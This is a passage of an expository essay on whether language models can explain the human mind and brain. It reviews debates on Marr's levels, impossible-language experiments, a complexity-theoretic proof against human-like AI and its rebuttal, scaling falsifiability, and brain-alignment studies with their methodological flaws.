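Jonas and Kording already had the kind of map Marblestone wants to fund, which weakens his case, but less than it seems to. A microprocessor doesn't learn, so it has no training objectives to discover, and those are what Marblestone hopes to find. Kording was also a co-author of the 2016 paper in which Marblestone first argued that the brain has many specialised objectives. Byrnes made a related distinction in *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished* (2022), arguing that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is dramatically easier than understanding the brain. He compared the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which an engineer can do without being able to explain what the trained network's units do.

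Defenders can also say that the tools have improved since 2017. Researchers can now sort millions of brain cells by the genes they use, which is how Chen's team counted cell types. In 2024 an international group published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In the same year Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined this kind of map with methods from AI. They built a network with the measured wiring of the fly's motion-vision system, then used gradient descent to set the unknown properties of its neurons and connections by training it to detect movement. The network's predictions of how particular types of neuron respond agreed with 26 earlier studies.

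That answers part of Jonas and Kording's challenge, because the researchers predicted what the neurons do from the wiring and a guess about the task. But they based the guess on decades of work on fly vision, and they took the training method from AI. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and nobody can guess as confidently what tasks most of it performs. The leading AI laboratories have not yet adopted a training objective or learning rule derived from a wiring map.

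## The case that imitation does not explain the mind

A system built without neuroscience could still help explain how the mind works, but many cognitive scientists doubt that language models do. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, compare the models to airplanes. A jet flies faster than any bird, but anyone who wants to know how a swallow flies still has to study swallows. They add that a scientific theory must offer an explanation people can follow, not just accurate predictions. Someone who agrees with them can still accept that scaling on language could produce human-like intelligence, while rejecting the claim that the resulting system would explain the mind.

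### Marr's three levels

Hassabis and his co-authors borrowed their distinction between goal, algorithm and machinery from Marr, who thought a full account of any information-processing system has to cover all three. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies his scheme to AI. The computational level covers what a system does and what problem it solves, the algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents information, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

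If a child and a pocket calculator both answer 56 to seven times eight, they match at the computational level but differ at the lower two. Most tests of language models check only the answers, so they concern the computational level. However, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between the lower two levels.

### Sharks, dolphins and talkative aliens

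Futrell and Mahowald think language models can serve as model systems, which scientists study to learn about something harder to examine, as biologists study mice to learn about human disease. Much of their case is historical. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but the same words in reverse order are not, although probably nobody had ever used either. He concluded that any statistical model would treat both as equally remote from English. As late as 2015, some of his followers argued that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless people built formal structure into the methods.

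A model that has learned grammar can still give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one if the ungrammatical sentence uses more common words. GPT-2, for example, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the gibberish 64 times as likely. To test grammar, researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". On such pairs, GPT-2 nearly always gives the correct verb the higher probability, while people produce the correct verb about 85% of the time.

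This supports Hinton's view that language need not be innate, though children may still learn it differently. Futrell and Mahowald draw a lesson about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. They think people's inborn biases may be softer, and less specific to language, than many linguists assumed.

Philip Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, replied to Futrell and Mahowald level by level. He spends little time on implementation, because the pioneers of these networks deliberately gave up trying to match biology. At the algorithmic level, Futrell and Mahowald expect convergence because, much as Hammond argues, a hard problem has few good solutions. Resnik answers that language is several problems, and that evolution often solves one problem in different ways. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while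 dolphins use echoes. He also notes that medical researchers study tumours in mice because they already know that mice and people share the relevant genetic pathways, and study influenza in ferrets because ferret lungs resemble ours. Enthusiasts for language models, by contrast, infer a shared mechanism from similar behaviour.

Resnik doubts that one elegant principle at the computational level will explain everything people do with language, because evolution patches old parts together. Anyone who proposes such a principle still has to show how a brain could carry it out in real time.

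He asks readers to imagine two aliens who arrive on Earth, read nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains. He then asks why anyone would expect to find human mechanisms in those brains.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, say they would be eager to study the aliens. They expect more convergence than Resnik does, partly because people seem to process sounds, grammar and meaning together rather than in separate stages. They also think dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks, even if the sharks caught prey in a completely different way, because the scientists would have to reconsider what catching prey requires.

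That is a good reason to study language models, but it gives up the inference that Resnik was attacking. If we study sharks for how they differ from dolphins, we can't use them to find out how dolphins hunt. Resnik is right that fluent conversation is poor evidence of a shared mechanism, but Futrell and Mahowald are also right that a second system with the same ability is too useful to ignore. *The New Associationism* (2026) discusses what AI would teach us about human learning if it proved to be a good model of it, while acknowledging that today's systems are trained on far more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart and fail in ways people don't.

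Other commentators on the article were also divided. Chomsky had long considered it a mystery how people keep producing new sentences that fit the situation but aren't dictated by it. Chandra Sripada, Andrew McInnerney and Richard Lewis argue that language models are the first workable scientific models of this ability. They point to mechanisms that may be responsible, such as the millions of fine-grained features that models use to distinguish contexts. These mechanisms would explain how a machine produces such sentences, but Resnik disputes whether people do it the same way.

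Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips accept that a model's probabilities help predict which words will slow a reader down, but they want an account of the mental steps that take the extra time. They recall that in the 1960s psychologists tried to explain why a sentence is difficult by counting the grammatical operations needed to derive it, an idea the field now teaches mainly as a warning. Jeff Lidz and Katherine Howitt, in a commentary summarized in the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), object that the models don't explain how a child's language develops.

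Futrell and Mahowald also want an explanation. They reject the view, which they associate with Hinton among others, that complex behaviour may be too messy for any theory people could understand. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a belief need not be a particular state of the brain, even though we predict people's behaviour very well by talking about their beliefs. For example, you believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, though you may never have thought about it before now. Grammar could be real in the same sense, as a pattern that describes both brains and language models without being a separate part of either. If so, linguists could use one theory for both, but they would still have to develop it.

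### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, object to the capability claim as well. They set out to prove that learning a human-like system from human behaviour is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but would take an astronomical amount of time or data for anything but trivially simple situations.

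The researchers imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw flawless examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The researchers also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. Ingenia's task is to find a program, small enough to fit in the available memory, that matches human behaviour slightly better than chance.

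Suppose B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set that would be human-like in situation s. A program that picks at random succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|, the size of one set divided by the size of the other. Ingenia needs a program A for which

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits in the description of the situation, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With 100-bit descriptions and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program would pass if it succeeded 1.01% of the time. The learning method also doesn't have to find such a program every time it runs.

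The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you examples, each with a string of bits and a one-bit answer, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some small, efficient program predicts every answer, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. A secret code shows why this is hard, because a short program that contains the key gets every answer right, while to everybody else the answers look like coin tosses. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

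1. Suppose that some fast method could solve Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and feed its examples to this method, as if they were situations and human behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If not, there probably isn't one.
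5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no fast method can solve Ingenia's problem.

They conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They also criticize what they call makeism, the belief that building cognition is enough to explain it.

The trouble is in step 2. The examples in the puzzle can follow any rule that a computer can generate efficiently, including a secret code, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the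 photographs they respond to contain edges, surfaces and objects.

He shows how badly the proof fails by applying it to a different task. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same steps "prove" that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. The steps would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

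Van Rooij and colleagues allow any method and assume that a human-like program exists. A method that ignored the examples and just printed that program would immediately solve the problem for human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but the theorem has to cover it, so the theorem can only be about methods that must also handle every other kind of data. Its standard for success is also so low that language models seem to far exceed it for at least one kind of human behaviour, since they continue a piece of writing sensibly much more often than chance would allow.

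Guerzhoy considers whether the argument could be repaired by noting that people with pencil and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption, so some of their behaviour may be unlearnable. He replies that nobody could predict the output of a secret code without knowing the secret, and that failing to do so would hardly make a system less human-like. A successful repair would have to give a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and show that no learner could have inductive biases suited to it.

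Guerzhoy (2026) adds in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that physical processes on Earth did produce creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, we owe our existence to an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against broad claims that human-level language is intractable, but less against the argument from van Rooij's team, because evolution did not work from examples of human behaviour.

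Guerzhoy has the better argument. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s, but it leaves open whether a method can learn to behave like a person. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't proved that one can. The case against makeism doesn't depend on the theorem. Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of a microprocessor, but having it didn't explain how the chip worked.

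Kodner and colleagues make a more modest argument from the mathematics of learning. No learner can master every possible language from a realistic amount of data, so any learner that succeeds must favour some languages over others. They conclude that language models are not blank slates, and that we should not assume they have no biases just because we don't know what the biases are. This much seems right, and researchers have tried to identify these biases by training models on languages that no human community would speak.

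### Impossible languages

In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors argued in the *New York Times* that systems like ChatGPT can learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally well. If so, their success with English does not help explain why human languages have the form they do.

Grammatical rules in human languages depend on phrases rather than counting words. An impossible language might mark a singular subject by putting "S" exactly four words after the verb, as in "The dog chase the cat across the S garden". In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on ordinary English and on versions with counting rules, reversed text or shuffled words. The models learned English more easily than any of the impossible versions.

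Bowers and Mitchell interpret the same results differently in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). They stress that the models learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the hardest one consisted of randomly shuffled words, which have no order to learn. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this misdescribes the study, since every impossible language was at least somewhat harder to learn than English.

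More recent figures show how both descriptions can seem fair. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared small and large models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table shows how much higher, in percent, perplexity was on each altered language than on a matching unaltered version.

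| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fully reversed | 1.1% | −0.5% | – |
| Marker four tokens after the verb | 8.1% | 0.2% | – |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Even and odd positions separated | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Words shuffled by a fixed rule | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Words shuffled at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

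Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable, a position closer to Chomsky's. But they fine-tuned the large models, meaning they further trained models that had already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text. Similarly, an English speaker might pick up pig Latin in an afternoon, but that wouldn't show that a baby could learn it as easily as English. The effect of size is also less regular than it appears in the table. Among the Qwen models, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% as the number of weights grew from half a billion to 7 billion, and fell only in the largest model.

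A striking result on Chomsky's side comes from Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*. They trained some GPT-2 models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience papers, and others on the same papers with every character in reverse order. They then tested the models on BrainBench, which has 200 pairs of abstracts. In each pair, one abstract reports a study's real result and the other a plausible but false one. The abstract whose text a model predicted better counted as its choice. The backward models did as well as the forward ones, and the largest models of both kinds beat human neuroscientists.

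No person could learn neuroscience from reversed text, so this is good evidence that the models' success doesn't depend on a human way of learning. It is weaker evidence that they have no preference for human language, because reversing a text keeps all of its information. Suppose half of all two-word labels in a shop begin with "black", and 40% of those end in "tea". Then 20% of the labels are "black tea". Going backwards, if a quarter of the labels end in "tea" and 80% of those begin with "black", we get 20% again. The probabilities have the same product in either direction, so a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on a text whichever way it read.

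Real models are not perfect predictors, and the backward models had higher perplexity at every size. Luo and colleagues link this to the way people have shaped language for listeners who hear it in order, though some of the difference could come from how the reversed text was split into tokens. The forward models also agreed slightly more with the experts about which questions were hard (a correlation of 0.13, against 0.05 for the backward models), but the two kinds of model agreed far more with each other (0.69) than either did with the experts.

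Later studies have not settled the matter. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 mostly learned 12 real languages more easily than their impossible counterparts, but the two groups did not separate cleanly. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested a wider range of languages and alterations and found no systematic separation. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reported a final loss of 0.83 on natural text, 1.63 with an unnatural rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed text, but with only one training run for each. That is a much larger penalty for reversal than Jia's team found for GPT-2, which was almost none, so the result must depend heavily on how researchers reverse and process the text.

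In 2025, Tim Hunter raised a more basic objection, that Kallini's team did not test Chomsky's contrast between rules that count words and rules that depend on phrases. The team compared a marker four words after the verb with a marker immediately after it, and neither position depends on a phrase. It is also uncertain how people handle impossible languages. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned impossible rules for a version of Italian about as well as real ones. However, activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, increased with learning only for the real rules, so the adults may have treated the impossible ones as a puzzle.

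Chomsky's claim is too strong for small models trained from scratch, which tend to have more difficulty learning some impossible languages. But these models can also learn things that people apparently can't learn as a native language, which counts against convergence. They may still be informative, and Futrell and Mahowald suggest asking which unnatural languages are difficult for models and which biases are responsible. One candidate is information locality, a preference for languages in which words that help predict each other stay close together. If people share this bias, it could help explain why human languages look as they do.

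### Can anyone test the scaling hypothesis?

Philosophers have also asked whether the belief in scaling is a scientific hypothesis. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide it into a weak and a strong version, which differ from Branwen's. Their weak version is that a model's loss falls along a predictable curve as researchers add computation. It would be false if the curve flattened, but they consider it uninteresting unless a lower loss brings new abilities. Their strong version is that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. If an expected ability fails to appear, a supporter can always say that the model needs to be bigger. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this an "empty check" and want supporters to name the abilities in advance.

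Psychologists also talk about abilities that emerge from simple parts, but they start with an ability that people are known to have and try to explain how it arises. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that researchers know what to look for in a machine. We have some idea of what a good exam result means in a person, because we know what else such people can usually do, but we know much less about what it means in a language model. Kodner's team makes the related point that we need a theory of human language ability before we can decide whether a model has matched it.

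The complaint is partly fair. Success can confirm the claim that "some larger model will be able to do this", but no single failure can refute it. Supporters can fix this by naming a task and a date, as Byrnes, who holds the opposing view, did when he predicted what language models would be unable to do. Correct predictions would support the capability claim, but not the explanation claim. To explain the abilities that appear, the hypothesis must also give us a way to predict which ones will.

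People who dismiss language models as "just next-token predictors" have a weaker case than any of these critics. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this habit "Justaism" and object that people who do it don't say what ability the models lack or how anyone knows. Futrell and Mahowald make the same argument as Astral Codex Ten's comparison with sense-data. They point out that children learn language from sound waves but can represent more than sounds.

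This reply does not answer Resnik's criticism, because he does say what is missing: evidence that language models and the human mind share a mechanism. Hussain and colleagues consider language models arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. The best-known example is Centaur, which researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. No matter how accurate those predictions become, they remain at Marr's computational level.

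## Do language models match brain recordings?

People who defend the convergence claim cite brain alignment as evidence beyond behaviour. Brain alignment is how well a language model's internal activity predicts brain recordings. The predictions are often better than chance, but researchers disagree about why.

### From a sentence to a score

A typical study goes like this:

1. People read or listen to a text while researchers record their brains. An fMRI scanner tracks blood flow, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Electrodes on the surface of the brain pick up electrical activity almost instantly, but usually only people awaiting surgery for epilepsy have them.
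2. A language model processes the same text, and the researchers save the activity of the units in one of its layers.
3. Using most of the text, they fit a regression that predicts each voxel or electrode from the activity of the model's units. This regression is the encoding model.
4. They use it to predict the brain's response to the rest of the text, and calculate the correlation between the prediction and the recording.
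5. They compare this correlation with the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that such noisy data allow.

A layer of GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 units, while one widely used experiment has brain recordings for only 384 sentences. An ordinary regression could fit the recordings for all 384 perfectly and still fail to predict the recording for a new sentence. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

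In this invented example, a layer has two units and the researchers predict one voxel's activity. Each number is the amount by which activity is above or below average.

| Sentence | Purpose | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted voxel | Recorded voxel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitting | 1 | 1 | – | 4 |
| 2 | Fitting | 1 | −1 | – | 0 |
| 3 | Fitting | −1 | 1 | – | −1 |
| 4 | Fitting | −1 | −1 | – | −3 |
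| 5 | Testing | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 6 | Testing | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| 7 | Testing | −1 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 8 | Testing | 0 | −1 | −1.2 | −1 |

Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty (here 1) times the sum of the squared weights. Because the two units are uncorrelated in sentences 1 to 4, we can calculate each weight separately. For each unit, we multiply its activity by the voxel's in each of these sentences, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the unit's squared activity plus the penalty. Unit 1 gets a weight of 8 / (4 + 1) = 1.6, and unit 2 gets 6 / (4 + 1) = 1.2. Over the four test sentences, the correlation between prediction and recording is 3.2 / √(8 × 6), or about 0.46.

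No model could reach a correlation of 1, because heartbeats, head movements and wandering attention all add noise to the recordings. To estimate the highest achievable correlation, researchers often test how well they can predict one person's responses from other people's. If that correlation is 0.60, a model with a correlation of 0.46 has a normalised score of 0.46 / 0.60, or about 77%.

Scores given as a percentage of the ceiling can make a very weak prediction look strong. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) lists ceilings from 0.086 in one experiment to 0.559 in another. A raw correlation of 0.07 would be 81% of the lower ceiling but only 13% of the higher one.

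The regression can also weight the model's units in any way. A good score means that some weighted sum of their activity rises and falls with the brain's. It doesn't mean the model uses that sum for anything, or that the brain computes it in the same way.

### Bigger models, slightly better scores

The best-known early success came in 2021, when Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one set it appeared to account for 100% of the activity that any model could have predicted. As Feghhi and colleagues recount, Schrimpf's team took this as evidence that the brain, too, may be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer's architecture is brain-like even before training.

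In 2024, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier tested whether larger language models predict brain recordings better (*fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*). They used fMRI recordings of 49 English speakers listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in nine runs of about ten minutes each. They averaged the responses across people to reduce noise, and always tested the regression on a run they had not used to fit it.

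The 28 models ranged from 124 million to 14.2 billion weights. In the quarter of voxels where listeners' responses agreed most, the average correlation rose from roughly 0.40 for the smallest models to 0.46 for the largest. The increase was almost linear in the logarithm of model size (r = 0.95), at about 0.03 for each tenfold increase in size.

The larger models' advantage was greater on the left side of the brain, which mainly handles language in about 90% of people. Earlier encoding studies had mostly produced puzzlingly symmetrical maps, as did the smallest GPT-2 here. The largest model predicted the left side better than the right, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier ruled out the explanation that recordings from the left are cleaner. This is one of the more persuasive results for convergence, because nothing in the regression favours one side of the brain.

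*Scale matters*, by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, reports a similar logarithmic trend with electrode recordings from ten epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. It covers models from 82 million to 70 billion weights. Four of the models came from the same family and had learned from the same text, so they differed mainly in size. Of these, the model with 20 billion weights outperformed the one with 125 million in four of the five brain regions compared. Across all the models, though, the scores levelled off at around 7 billion weights, and one of the paper's reviewers thought the graph might even show a decline after 13 billion.

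#### More units to choose from

As in the comparisons between AI models, some of the advantage may come simply from having more units and layers. As a baseline, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier assigned each word its own list of random numbers, which identified the word but revealed nothing about its meaning. These lists predicted brain activity better than chance, and lists of 1,024 numbers did better than lists of 300, which suggests that the number of units alone could matter. The researchers also kept only the best layer for each voxel, which favours models with more layers.

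Attempts to correct for this have produced different results. *Scale matters* compressed every model's activity to the same number of dimensions and found that larger models still did better, though all the scores fell. AlKhamissi and colleagues instead picked the same number of units from each model, choosing those that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words. (Neuroscientists use the same contrast to locate the language network in a person's brain.) With this control, alignment fell slightly as models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights.

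AlKhamissi's team found that picking more units hardly changed the ranking, so using a fixed number probably didn't put large models at a disadvantage, even though it discards most of a large layer. A more important difference from the other studies may be that all their models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, whereas many of the larger models in the other studies were also newer and better trained. What a model has learned seems to matter more than how many weights it has. Among Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's ten largest models, size no longer predicted the match with the brain (r = 0.30, which could easily be chance), but scores on a language test still did (r = 0.83).

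#### The layers that match best

A model's middle layers usually match brain recordings best. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* tests this pattern as one of two hypotheses against 25 fMRI studies. *Scale matters* suggests that a model's early and middle layers build up an abstract representation of the text in context, while its later layers specialise in choosing the next token. In larger models, the best-matching layer tends to come relatively earlier.

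This fits poorly with the idea that models match brains because both predict the next word. If that idea were right, we might expect the match to be closest in the layers that specialise in prediction. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a more direct test with people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted brain activity in all three languages. But surprisal, which measures how unlikely each word is according to the model's predictions, did not reproduce how the match varied across layers. The researchers concluded that the match is more robust than people had realised but less informative about shared mechanisms.

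### What training adds

Researchers can compare a model with earlier versions of itself to see what it was learning when its match with the brain improved. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia family, whose developers had saved copies throughout training. They compared 34 copies of each model with five sets of brain recordings. The match barely changed over the first 128 million training tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion. The remaining 290 billion or so tokens added almost nothing.

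AlKhamissi's team also tested the models' grammar with pairs of sentences like the ones about keys and cabinets, and their knowledge and reasoning with questions about science, social situations and everyday physics. Grammar scores levelled off early, much as alignment did, while the other scores kept rising. The team concluded that alignment follows grammatical competence, which fits Fedorenko's evidence that the brain's language network doesn't do general reasoning.

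This reading is plausible, but the timing alone can't establish it. Any two things that rise early in training and then level off will be correlated, and a model also learns what common words mean in that period. The team's check on a second model, SmolLM2, also adds less than they suggest. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, its average alignment rose almost as much (from 0.50 to 0.54) as its average score for knowledge and reasoning (from 0.52 to 0.57).

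The study's result on prediction is stronger evidence against the convergence claim. Early in training, the models that predicted text better also matched the brain better. They also became better at predicting how long 180 people spent reading each word, since people slow down at words they don't expect. These relationships faded after about 2 billion tokens. In the larger models, alignment with the brain and alignment with reading times eventually moved in opposite directions.

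AlKhamissi's team link this to the point at which models become better than people at predicting the next token. A model that has read a vast number of local news reports may easily predict an obscure mayor's name that makes most readers pause. The team infer that such models rely on different mechanisms from people, but two systems with the same mechanism could also expect different words if they had read different amounts. The finding still undermines the hope that lower loss will keep bringing models closer to the brain.

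Averages across recordings also hide very large differences. These are the scores for the version of SmolLM2 that had read 4 trillion tokens:

| Recordings | What people did | Noise ceiling | Model's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (fMRI) | Read short passages | 0.086 and 0.144 (two experiments) | 105% |
| Fedorenko (electrodes) | Read eight-word sentences | 0.222 | 82% |
| Tuckute (fMRI) | Read six-word sentences | 0.559 | 63% |
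| Blank (fMRI) | Listened to stories | 0.178 | 13% |
| Narratives (fMRI) | Listened to stories | 0.181 | 5% |

A score of 105% is possible because the ceiling is an estimate, here from groups of nine and six people, and it can be too low. The scores for stories may be so poor partly because each came from only five listeners. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier got much better results with a story after averaging recordings from 49 people, so the amount and quality of the recordings can matter as much as the model.

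### High scores without any language

Schrimpf's 100% result came from the Pereira recordings, and Feghhi's team reanalyzed them to find out what the models were predicting. Nine people read 96 passages of four sentences each, and six people read another 72 passages. Each brain scan came at the end of a sentence.

Schrimpf's team shuffled the sentences before dividing them into groups for fitting and testing the regression. But brain activity measured by fMRI changes slowly, so neighbouring scans look alike whatever the person is reading. Suppose a voxel's activity for three successive sentences is 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and only the second sentence is in the test group. A regression that can identify which passage the sentence belongs to can predict 0.9 by averaging the activity for the first and third sentences, without using any of the words in the second.

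To test the limits of this trick, Feghhi's team built a model that contained no language. It gave each sentence numbers that were similar to those of neighbouring sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those of any other passage. With shuffled sentences, it predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It also accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63% in the second.

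When the researchers kept each passage within a single group, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed. The early and late layers had matched the brain best under shuffling, but now the middle layers did. Conclusions about the brain based on the original ranking would therefore have been wrong.

The success of untrained models also has a simple explanation. Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict in the first experiment and 100% in the second. A network with random weights can carry both kinds of information. Its units tend to produce a small positive average for each token, so summing over the tokens gives a larger total for a longer sentence. GPT-2 also marks each token's position by adding a fixed set of numbers to it.

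AlKhamissi's team found that untrained models kept about half the score of trained ones, even when whole topics were held back. Networks that combined information from several words did better than networks that used only the last word, and the team concluded that combining words over time is itself brain-like. But the untrained networks also did better with fixed signals for word position, as one would expect if Feghhi's explanation is right.

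Feghhi's team then asked how much of the trained GPT2-XL's score they could reproduce with simple features, adding them one at a time:

| Features in the simple model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| … plus a fixed meaning for each word | 81% | 90% |
| … plus which sense of the word applies | 86% | 93% |
| … plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

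Most of the score came from features that ignore how words combine. The score was also small, with GPT2-XL explaining only about 3% to 4% of the variation in the recordings when whole passages were kept together. A word's position in the sentence accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained on the Fedorenko recordings, and the model did no better than chance on the Blank recordings.

In a broader analysis in *Nature Communications*, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, the same group (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) concluded that shuffled data had contributed to influential but spurious findings. They added that the way researchers extract a model's activity can favour one class of models over another. The number of words heard per second, together with position, predicted the recordings in the study about as well as trained models did.

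The published article is milder than its 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The preprint attributed the interesting connections between models and brains in three sets of recordings largely to fragile methods and overlooked factors. The published version attributes "some apparent alignment" to these problems and acknowledges that many studies avoid them.

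### What the criticism leaves standing

The studies of model size avoid the worst of these mistakes. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier tested each regression on a complete ten-minute run, and the *Scale matters* team tested theirs on an unbroken segment of the podcast. Both also compared language models with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Language models did better in both studies, so the recordings contain something that a list of word meanings doesn't capture. Feghhi's team themselves warn that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in recordings with more data from each person.

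*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) addresses a different worry, that a model with enough dimensions will correlate with almost anything. Parra still found a match between language models and brain recordings after reducing the number of dimensions, and also when using new measures of similarity.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity badly while staying good at predicting text. These models did worse on tests of language, especially of meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that brain alignment is crucial to strong performance. But the models may have done worse because they lost information that any system needs to use language, however it works. Brain recordings contain information about meaning and grammar, so a model that has to avoid matching them may have to discard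 some of it.

Language models and brains share information about word meanings, and Feghhi's results don't refute that real similarity. They do show that a brain score is a poor test of anything more. Adding up fixed word meanings gives the same total for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so researchers need sentences like these to test whether models and brains combine words in similar ways. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports an fMRI study in *eLife* that used such sentences. When meaning depended on word order as well as vocabulary, language models organised the sentences quite differently from people.

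*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for patterns in the brain activity that models fail to predict. It used a language model to suggest what the badly predicted parts of stories had in common, and the main answers were social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on material about these subjects improved its predictions of brain activity. This shows a gap between the model and people, but also that the right further training can narrow it, as supporters of scaling would expect. The recordings all came from people following stories, so other gaps may have gone unnoticed.

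### Predicting the brain without explaining it

All these studies start with a model trained on text and then compare it with brain recordings. Some laboratories now train large networks directly on the recordings, hoping that scaling will bring the same steady gains it brought to language models. Researchers call these networks foundation models of the brain because they intend to use each one for many purposes.

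In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain responses to video, sound and text. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presents it as a way to understand how the brain processes complex stimuli. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, TRIBE v2 learned from more than 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings of 720 people. Three existing AI models first process the video, sound and text that a person receives. A transformer then combines their outputs and predicts the response at 70,000 points in the brain. Its accuracy was still rising as Meta's researchers added recordings.

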